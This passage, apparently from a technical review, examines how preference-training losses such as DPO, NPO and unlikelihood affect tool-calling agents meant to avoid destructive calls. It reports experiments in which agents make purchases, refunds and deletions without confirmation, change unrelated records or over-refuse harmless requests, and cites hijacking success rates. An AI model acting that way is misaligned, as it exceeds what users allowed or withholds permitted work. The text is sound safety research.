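For example, suppose the closing quotation mark in the deletion call has a probability of 0.99 after `tmp` but 0.90 after `data`, because the model sometimes continues with a subfolder. DPO pushes the mark's logit up after `tmp` with a strength of 0.01 and down after `data` with a strength of 0.10. If 80% of each push carries over to the other context, the net push after `tmp` is 0.01 − 0.08, or −0.07, so the correct call becomes less likely to end properly. This result depends on the ending being more probable after the right token than after the wrong one, which Yuan and colleagues assume, following Pal and colleagues.

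An experiment tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. In one dataset, each response was a single word, positive or negative. Other datasets added the same ending, short or long, to both responses. The chosen response became more likely only when it was a single word, and it lost more probability with the long ending than with the short one. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but the comparison is clean because only the ending changed.

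A model can usually predict the brackets and quotation marks in a tool call with near certainty, so the early losses should be small. A free-text argument after the path would carry more risk. A trainer can reduce that risk by putting the decisive argument last, so that only punctuation follows it.

### Displacement in a single token

Removing the shared ending doesn't always prevent displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After a first round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, DPO still made those answers less likely:

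| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The probabilities show the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts. Razin and colleagues call a shift from "Yes" to a variant of "yes" benign and a shift from "No" to "Yes" catastrophic.

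This happens because of the layers before the last one. Yuan and colleagues proved that a single chosen token gains probability, but only for a model whose hidden state stays fixed. In a real network, DPO also moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may match another token's vector better than the chosen token's.

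Suppose each list has two numbers, with (2, 1) for `old_logs`, (2, 2) for `logs` and (−1, −2) for `data`, and a trainer prefers `old_logs` over `logs`. Moving the hidden state by the difference, (0, −1), lowers the logit of `old_logs` by 1 and that of `logs` by 2. This favours `old_logs` over `logs`, as intended, but the same move raises the logit of `data` by 2. DPO also raises the chosen token directly through the last layer, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. A pair that concerns only log files could therefore make an agent more likely to delete the customers' records.

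Other pairs in the training data add to the problem. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one DPO step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, but a step on a whole batch made many chosen responses less likely. They attribute this partly to responses with related meanings. Razin and colleagues' analysis identifies another cause, which is that the chosen response to one prompt can also be the rejected response to another. Trainers create this situation on purpose when they use context pairs, because a model trained without such pairs can learn to avoid `data` everywhere. They then have to watch more closely for displacement.

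### Similar hidden states, and the trouble with filtering

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which pairs are likely to cause displacement. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \Bigl(\sum_t h_t^{+}\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\sum_t h_t^{-}\Bigr) - \Bigl\|\sum_t h_t^{+}\Bigr\|^2$$

where $h_t^{+}$ and $h_t^{-}$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts token $t$ of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

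If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a pair of 20-token calls would score 0. Preferring a 24-token call that adds a safeguard over a 20-token call without it would score 480 − 576, or −96. Reversing the preference would give +80. Real hidden states vary, but they point in broadly similar directions. In one of Razin and colleagues' tests, more than 99% of the dot products were positive. A pair whose preferred call drops a safeguard is therefore riskier than one whose preferred call adds it, even though the edit is the same.

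To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two chat datasets and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's CHES score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, as predicted. Edit distance didn't predict displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in almost every group selected by edit distance.

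That result seems to contradict Pal and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about minimal edits. UltraFeedback's answers are free-form and come from different models, so even its most similar pairs probably differ by far more than one folder name. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups blame similar pairs for displacement but measure similarity differently.

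Razin and colleagues then showed how much displacement can damage safety training. They gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unsafe requests and collected two answers to each. They always ranked a refusal above an answer that complied, and used a reward model to rank the answers when both refused or both complied. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, although the training was meant only to make the models refuse.

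The most effective remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Most high-scoring pairs consisted of two refusals or two compliant answers.

For tool calls, this filter would discard the pairs a trainer most wants. It scores each pair by how alike the hidden states of its two responses are. The calls that delete `tmp` and `data` have identical hidden states up to the folder name and probably similar ones after it, so they would score high, much as two refusals do. The pairs most likely to remain would pair a refusal or a question with a deletion, and DPO on those makes the agent less likely to call the tool.

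The pairs of refusals that Razin and colleagues removed resemble pairs of safe deletions. If deleting either `tmp` or `cache` would satisfy the user, training the model to prefer `tmp` teaches it little about safety and risks moving probability to a worse output. A trainer can therefore leave out such pairs and keep those in which the edit changes whether the call does harm.

### Keeping the safe call likely

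If the trainer keeps the similar pairs, the loss has to keep the probability of the chosen call from falling. The simplest way is to add $\alpha$ times an ordinary likelihood loss on that call. Razin and colleagues found that a likelihood term also prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering raised refusal rates more.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the weight $\alpha$ is hard to set. If it is too small, DPO's problem remains. With the common settings of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.1 for $\beta$, the likelihood term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and keeps pushing after DPO's push has faded. When they trained a small Qwen model on a fraction of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, the combination drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference. On the deletion call, that would leave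 no probability for `cache`. LPO used a much smaller weight.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen call becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Let $R^{+}$ and $R^{-}$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected calls to the reference. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(R^{+} - R^{-} - \lambda\max(0, -R^{+})\bigr)$$

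where $\lambda$ sets the size of the extra penalty. Under ordinary DPO, a model that halves the probability of the safe call still improves its loss if it cuts the dangerous call by more than half. With $\lambda$ at 5, it has to cut the dangerous call by a factor of more than 64. That is much stricter, but a model can easily make a rare call 64 times rarer. Cho and colleagues object on these grounds that DPO-Positive still lets the rejected response dominate. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on summaries, though, it did raise the probability of the chosen responses while DPO lowered it.

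Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the model can gain from the rejected response. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected call's probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^{-}\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi(y^{-}\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)$$

Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and they recommend 0.5. With that value, the mixture can never fall below half the reference probability, however rare the call becomes. For a single pair, if every step lowers the loss, the chosen call keeps at least half of its original probability, so `tmp` could fall from 0.90 to no lower than 0.45.

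| Method | Instructions (IFEval), 0.5B model | Instructions (IFEval), 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first in all three columns, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Its lead over DPO-Positive on GSM8K is about 12 problems out of 1,319, which could be chance. Cho and colleagues also trained on general chat and reasoning data rather than on pairs that differ by a minimal edit.

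The bound is a serious drawback when the rejected call is dangerous, because lowering the probability of `data` from 0.02 to zero can widen the gap in the loss by at most log 2. Lowering it to 0.002 already gives 86% of that, so the loss does little to make the dangerous call rarer than one in 500. As the probability falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the push on the rejected call drops from half the push on the chosen call to about 9% of it. Any further widening of the gap has to come mostly from making `tmp` more likely, at the expense of `cache`. Like GAW-PO, Bounded-DPO also makes `delete_path` more likely, because the shared tokens before the edit keep a positive net weight.

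Anchored preference optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, gives each response its own target. The version called APO-zero uses

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(R^{+}) + \sigma(R^{-})$$

which rewards a chosen response for becoming more likely than under the reference and a rejected one for becoming less likely. On the CLAIR pairs it did far better than DPO, gaining 7.65 points against 0.55 in the best pass. On a later edition of the same benchmark, the difference was much smaller, 5.95 against 5.05. A second version, APO-down, deliberately lowers both responses and is meant for chosen answers that are worse than what the model already writes. On CLAIR pairs its best result was a loss of 1.05 points.

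APO-zero protects the chosen call only after the rejected one has lost a lot of probability. At the first step, its gradient points in the same direction as DPO's, so the condition for displacement is the same. The push on the rejected call then weakens as that call becomes less likely, while the push on the chosen call continues. In a chat answer of several hundred tokens, the log-ratio can change enough to weaken the push on the rejected answer fairly soon. In a short call with $\beta$ at 0.1, the push on `data` still has 89% of its initial strength when `data` is a thousand times less likely than at the start. With $\beta$ at 1, it has 0.4%. Moving APO-zero from chat to tool calls would therefore require a larger $\beta$.

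Protecting the chosen response need not narrow the reward gap between it and the rejected response. *ACPO* (2026) reports that an asymmetric constraint kept the chosen response's reward comparatively steady in a vision-language model and reached nearly the same final gap as DPO.

All of these losses protect the probability of the chosen call as a whole, so a rise in the probability of `tmp` can hide a fall in the probability of the closing bracket. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. It is therefore worth recording the probability of each token in the chosen call during training, as well as the product of those probabilities.

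A mask deals with the shared ending more directly, by removing the tokens after the edit from the preference loss. It can't prevent the kind of displacement that Razin and colleagues found in single tokens, because the decisive tokens themselves cause it. That case still needs a likelihood term, and context pairs determine which token the term makes more likely. For the running service that token is `tmp`, and for the retired one it is `data`, which the penalty would otherwise suppress everywhere.

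## Experiments on models that call tools

Kovalenko and Redchych ran the experiment closest to the problem of the deletion call. They applied unlikelihood, NPO and DPO to a small model that calls tools, and all three versions were worse than a control with no penalty at using tools they hadn't seen in training.

### Tools with declared effects

The experiment takes place in EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a declaration that classifies its effect as computing something, reading data, making a change the user can correct later, or making an irreversible change. The declaration also specifies which records the tool reads and writes, and whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once.

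These declarations let a program check a session without a judge model. The program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the data and applies three rules. The user must have confirmed every destructive call, the agent must not repeat an action such as sending an email, and it must read a record before changing it. The agent completes a task only if it reaches the goal, reports the right facts, changes nothing else and follows all three rules.

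Kovalenko and Redchych first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 6,000 good office sessions and 15,000 public examples of tool use. The model then completed 99% of ordinary office tasks, so they needed two harder tests. The first has 775 office tasks, with six irrelevant tools added and eight new kinds of request. The second has 547 tasks in an online shop, whose 17 tools never appear in training.

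### What the penalties covered

The two examples in each training pair share a conversation up to some point, then one continues with a good turn and the other with a bad one. Kovalenko and Redchych defined 19 classes of bad turn, one of which yielded no pairs. For most classes, programs made the bad turns, either by changing a correct turn or by finding a call that the agent could have left out. The remaining class consists of needless refusals, added to public examples where the right response was a call.

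For unlikelihood and NPO, the penalty covered the span from the first difference between the two turns to the start of their shared ending. How much of the call that includes depends on the mistake:

| Bad turn | Good turn | What the span covers |
|---|---|---|
| A call with a wrong argument value | the same call with the right value | little more than the value |
| A deletion without confirmation | a question to the user | nearly the whole call |
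| Several calls, one per item | one call to a tool that handles them all | most of the calls |
| A needless refusal | a call | nearly the whole refusal |

DPO compared the whole good turn with the whole bad one. Each class other than refusals had at most 400 pairs, so wrong argument values made up at most about 5% of the 7,576 training pairs.

Every model then trained for 300 more steps. For the penalised models, half of the batches were ordinary good examples and half were pairs. Each pair added a likelihood loss on the good turn and a negative loss with a weight of 0.3. The control trained only on ordinary good examples, whereas the penalised models also practised the good turns in the pairs. A stricter control would have trained on those turns without the penalty.

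### Safer in one count, worse at the work

The table shows results for sessions where the model could make several calls in one turn. An unconfirmed call is a payment, cancellation or refund made without the user's agreement. The last column comes from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark, and gives the share of 240 requests that the model correctly declined because no available tool could serve them.

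| Training | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed calls in the shop | Shop tasks with an unrelated change | Harder office tasks completed | Unsuitable tools declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4% | 7 | 2.2% | 51.7% | 88.8% |
| Control | 83.7% | 24 | 5.9% | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| Unlikelihood | 62.9% | 16 | 20.7% | 77.8% | 66.2% |
| NPO | 71.3% | 16 | 2.6% | 77.4% | 58.3% |
| DPO | 67.1% | 5 | 1.5% | 78.7% | 69.2% |

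Compared with the control, unlikelihood lowered completion in the shop by 20.8 percentage points, NPO lowered it by 12.4 and DPO by 16.6. Chance in the choice of tasks doesn't explain these losses. The 95% confidence interval for unlikelihood's loss is 16.5 to 24.9 points.

The fall in unconfirmed calls from 24 to 16 is much less certain. If the calls were independent, the difference of 8 would have a standard error of about 6. DPO's fall to 5 is too large to dismiss as noise, although the calls aren't all independent, because one session can contribute several. In one example, an agent made a correctly confirmed purchase and then ordered the item twice more when the user disliked its answer. The DPO model also made fewer unnecessary calls than the control, so part of its fall may come from doing less. The count of unconfirmed calls doesn't distinguish a purchase that went ahead after confirmation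 from one that never happened.

Unlikelihood made some safety problems worse. The model changed something unrelated to the task in about 113 shop sessions, compared with 32 for the control. On the harder office tasks, it broke the three safety rules about 33 times (0.043 violations per task), compared with about three times for the control. A trainer who looked only at unconfirmed purchases would have concluded that the penalty had made the agent safer.

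All three penalised models still completed at least 99% of ordinary tasks with the office tools. When they had to make one call at a time, the unlikelihood model's completion rate fell to 95.6%, while the control completed every task. The models could also still write calls, and all of them answered each of BFCL's 400 simplest Python requests with one. Most of the damage therefore appeared with tools that no penalty had covered, and testing only the penalised tools would have missed it.

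The shop tasks whose success rates fell most resembled a penalised mistake. The training pairs discouraged handling several items one at a time when a single call could handle them all, such as completing five tasks separately. In the shop, success at adding several items to the cart fell from 96% to 30% under unlikelihood. Success at telling the user that a product didn't exist fell from 72% to 28% under unlikelihood and to 46% under NPO.

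### The right tool with the wrong target

One kind of office task closely resembles choosing between `tmp` and `data`. The calendar has two events with the same title, and only the date shows which one the user wants to delete. The training pairs included wrong argument values, so the penalties could have helped here. The control completed 18 of the 29 such tasks, compared with 14 for unlikelihood, 16 for NPO and 15 for DPO. With so few tasks these differences could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

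No model learned to ask which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant, either, and all of them failed every one of those tasks. When the user asked for a reply to someone who had never written to them, the control handled 8 of 47 tasks correctly, compared with 1 for unlikelihood, 3 for NPO and 12 for DPO.

Unlikelihood pushes each token in a span in proportion to its probability, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose an agent makes a deletion that it should have asked about first, so the decisive token is the one that opens the call. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.01 and, once the call is open, gives each of the next 19 tokens a probability of 0.99, unlikelihood pushes each later token 99 times harder. The opening token then receives only about one part in 1,900 of the total push.

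The later tokens include the tool's name and the names of its arguments, which the agent needs once the user has confirmed. Good office examples could protect those tokens in the office, but there were no good shop examples. NPO mostly penalises the unlikely opening token, so it should damage the later tokens less. Kovalenko and Redchych didn't test this explanation, but a mask on the opening token alone would be a simple test.

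### Separating the refusals from the other mistakes

Two further runs used unlikelihood with only some of the pairs:

| Bad turns penalised | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed calls in the shop | Harder office tasks completed | Unsuitable tools declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 83.7% | 24 | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| All classes | 62.9% | 16 | 77.8% | 66.2% |
| All except refusals | 66.0% | 23 | 78.7% | 74.2% |
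| Refusals only | 87.8% | 16 | 78.7% | 36.2% |

The refusal pairs mainly made the model call tools more readily. Trained with only those pairs, it declined about 87 of the 240 requests that had no suitable tool, compared with 186 for the control. It also did better than the control in the shop, where nearly every task needs a call. The likelihood loss on the good turns may have contributed, since each of those turns was a call.

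The other 17 classes include deletions without confirmation, yet training on them left 23 unconfirmed calls in the shop, almost the same number as the control. Training on refusals alone left 16. So the modest improvement with unlikelihood training doesn't appear to come from penalising unconfirmed deletions.

Kovalenko and Redchych attribute the losses to the 17 classes. Their explanation fits the shop results, where completion fell to 66.0% with the classes and rose to 87.8% without them, but not the results on the harder office tasks, where both restricted runs scored 78.7%.

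### Changing the good examples instead

Kovalenko and Redchych also started again from the original model, this time changing the good examples and using no penalty. In one version, about 300 office tasks lacked the tool they needed, so the agent had to say it couldn't do the job. In another, the tool descriptions included the declared effects, and one in three office sessions used different tool names. A third version added 1,500 "near misses", in which the available tools were on the right topic but couldn't do what the user asked. For example, a tool that calculates an internal rate of return can't calculate an external one.

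| Good examples | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed calls in the shop | Harder office tasks completed | Unsuitable tools declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 82.6% | 24 | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| With missing tools | 77.9% | 42 | 83.7% | 75.0% |
| With declared effects | 83.9% | 19 | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| With near misses | 73.9% | 64 | 83.0% | 89.6% |

As intended, the near misses led the model to decline unsuitable tools about as often as the original model had, which none of the penalties achieved. The missing tools had a useful side effect in the office, where the agent handled 57.5% of requests to reply to someone who had never written, up from 19.1%.

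But in the shop, training on good examples can also make an agent lose safe calls, even when no dangerous call is penalised. After training on near misses, the model bought and refunded without asking. The share of purchases it completed correctly fell from 32% to 7%, and the share of refunds for delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. A smaller model, Falcon3-3B, went from 6.20 shop tool calls per task to 0.01 after training with missing tools.

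Showing the declared effects, the gentlest change, raised the share of purchases made after confirmation from 32% to 50%, but the overall reduction in safety violations wasn't statistically significant.

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude from these results that negative examples don't substitute for good ones. The comparison favours the good examples somewhat, because the models trained on them made two passes over about 21,000 examples, while the penalties were applied only in the last 300 steps. A longer or stronger penalty might have changed more, though the shop results give little reason to think it would have changed the right things.

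### A first round with three errors

An earlier round of the same experiment went much worse. Completion in the shop fell to between 15.9% and 65.1%, compared with 80.3% for that round's control. NPO produced repeated tokens in 48% of the harder office tasks, and NPO and DPO left many calls unclosed.

Kovalenko and Redchych found three errors. The first was including closing tags in the bad span. The second was applying $\beta$ to the span's average log-probability per token instead of its total. NPO is supposed to weaken as the total falls. Suppose each token in a 20-token span has become 2.7 times less likely, so its log-probability has fallen by 1. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, NPO's strength factor $w$ drops to 0.24 if it is calculated from the total, but only to 0.95 if it is calculated from the average. Training therefore kept lowering the tokens' probability until each was, on average, about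 ten trillion times less likely than under the reference model.

The third error was using the original model as the reference instead of the fine-tuned model from which the penalised training started. Fine-tuning on good examples had already made each bad token about 1,100 times less likely. For a 20-token span, a correctly scaled NPO loss would therefore have started with a strength of about two millionths, which is effectively no penalty. With the per-token average, the strength started at 0.66, so the scaling error hid the error in the reference.

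The first round also started from a model trained on a different set of examples, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the longer span. Some details suggest that the longer span alone wasn't enough to leave calls unclosed. Kovalenko and Redchych report unclosed calls only for NPO and DPO, not for unlikelihood, which uses neither $\beta$ nor a reference model. In the corrected round, DPO still covered the whole bad turn, including its closing tag, yet scored 84.5% on BFCL's standard calls, compared with 85.5% for the control. But DPO also makes the closing tag of the good turn more likely, which unlikelihood and NPO don't do directly.

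The negative loss had fallen to zero in the first round, as it would in a successful run. Kovalenko and Redchych found the failure only when they let the models carry out tasks.

### Why this doesn't settle the question of masks

Unlikelihood and NPO both used a kind of mask, since the penalty left out the tokens that the good and bad turns shared at the start and end. The losses in the shop therefore show that leaving out shared tokens isn't enough to prevent collateral damage. They don't show whether it reduces the damage, because no corrected run applied the same penalty to whole calls.

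DPO can't fill that gap because it both covers whole turns and uses a different loss, so a difference between DPO and NPO could come from either. Because all the classes except refusals stayed together, no run shows the effect of penalising only the tokens of wrong argument values. A direct test would take pairs of calls that differ in one argument, apply the same loss once to that argument and once to the whole call, and keep everything else the same.

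NPO's results also varied a lot between runs. With a second random seed, NPO matched its control on the harder office tasks, but it completed 8.2 points fewer shop tasks than in the first run and made 53 unconfirmed calls instead of 16. Unlikelihood's results were more stable. Its second run completed 16.8 points fewer shop tasks than the second control. Kovalenko and Redchych didn't repeat DPO, so its count of 5 comes from one run.

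The count of unconfirmed calls also misses some dangerous ones. The scripted user agrees to anything it recognises as a proposal, even one to act on the wrong person or item, and the checking program then treats the call as confirmed. For example, the user would agree if an agent proposed to delete `data` instead of `tmp`. The tasks are also short, with about two calls each in the best solution, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters. Bigger models might distinguish the situations that this one confused, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

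### Refusal training that switches a tool off

In the shop, the penalised models mostly went on calling tools but made worse choices. *Before Retrieval Begins* shows that training a model to refuse can have a more drastic effect. The researchers trained seven models for about 60 steps on 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool. They then tested how often each model used a web page retriever.

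| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before | Calls on harmful requests, after | Calls on harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

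Before training, all seven models called the retriever on nearly all the harmless requests, but afterwards Granite and Mistral-7B never called it. Qwen had the opposite problem and wrote repeated tool-call tokens, which explains why its calls rose on harmful requests.

The same recipe preserved nearly all harmless calls in three models and, in two of them, removed more than half of the harmful ones. A trainer can't assume that a recipe that preserves tool use in one model will do so in another. The refusals may not have caused the collapses in tool use, though. The harmless examples also had only text answers, so all 160 examples taught the model to reply without a call. A control trained on just the 80 harmless examples would help to separate the effect of the refusals from that of the text-only answers, but the paper reports no such run. The recipe also lacked an obvious protection, which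 is to include harmless tool calls among the good examples.

Experiments that change a model while it runs have had similar results. *Behavior Beyond Text* describes adding different amounts of an internal refusal signal to five models. A small amount reduced Mistral-7B's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests and left its harmless tool use unchanged. The amount needed to remove nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones. Whenever a model still called a tool on more than a tenth of harmful requests, more than half of those calls were unsafe.

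### Preferences between whole sessions

MOSAIC, a training method from Microsoft Research, applies its training signal even more broadly than whole-turn DPO does. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used it to train three models to plan, optionally write a safety check, and then either call a tool or refuse by calling a refusal tool, which ends the session.

The model attempts each task four times. A judge model compares every pair of complete sessions and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A session earns 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie. Correct formatting adds up to 2 points to the reward, which discourages malformed calls, and long turns reduce it. GRPO then applies the result to everything the model wrote, including its plans, safety checks and calls, but not to the tools' output.

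Suppose three sessions delete `tmp` and the fourth deletes `data`. If the judge treats the three safe sessions as equal, each earns 2 and the dangerous one earns 0. If we ignore the other parts of the reward, GRPO gives each safe session an advantage of 0.58 and the dangerous one −1.73. If the dangerous session made nine good calls before the deletion, all nine also get −1.73. The corresponding calls in the safe sessions can offset this penalty only to the extent that the sessions are alike.

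Agarwal and colleagues tested the models on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which each harmful task has a harmless version with the same kind of work:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before | Harmful tasks refused, after | Harmless tasks refused, before | Harmless tasks refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 87% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% | 89% | 13% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% | 88% | 43% | 19% |

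In every model, training moved the refusal rates for harmful and harmless tasks in the same direction. The trade-off was good for Qwen2.5, which refused 13 percentage points more of the harmful tasks and only 2 points more of the harmless ones. It was poor for Qwen3 on this test, although training raised that model's completion of harmless tasks on another benchmark from 44% to 85%, because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning. Phi-4 had been refusing too much. Training corrected that, but direct attempts to hijack the model with malicious instructions then succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%.

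On BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, MOSAIC raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21.0% to 28.5%. A signal on whole sessions therefore doesn't always make an agent use its tools less. The judge can also mark down sessions in which the agent refused a harmless task, which isn't possible with a dataset of dangerous calls.

The judge's scoring method also mattered. When it scored each session separately instead of comparing pairs, Qwen2.5 refused 79% of harmful tasks, down from 87%, and direct hijacking succeeded 51% of the time, up from 42%. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a single score tends to miss the difference between an agent that refuses at once and one that stops only after several unsafe steps. Both versions applied their signal to the whole session, so this comparison does not test the effect of confining it to particular tokens. AgentHarm measures whether an agent recognises a malicious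 request, which is a different skill from choosing the right folder for an honest user.

### Safety training in commercial coding agents

Developers of commercial agents also train against destructive calls. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, has a section on avoiding data-destructive actions. In it, OpenAI warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous operation, and lists safety training as a mitigation. The cards for GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI, 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also have sections on this risk.

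The term "safety training" could mean a penalty on a flag, a preference between two commands or a reward for a whole session. The best choice may differ even among the commands that OpenAI gives as examples. A forced `git push` can overwrite other people's work, and the `--force` flag distinguishes it from an ordinary push, so a mask could isolate that flag. But `git clean -xfd` deletes every file that Git doesn't track, so the danger depends on what the folder contains, and the training has to teach the agent to look at the files first.
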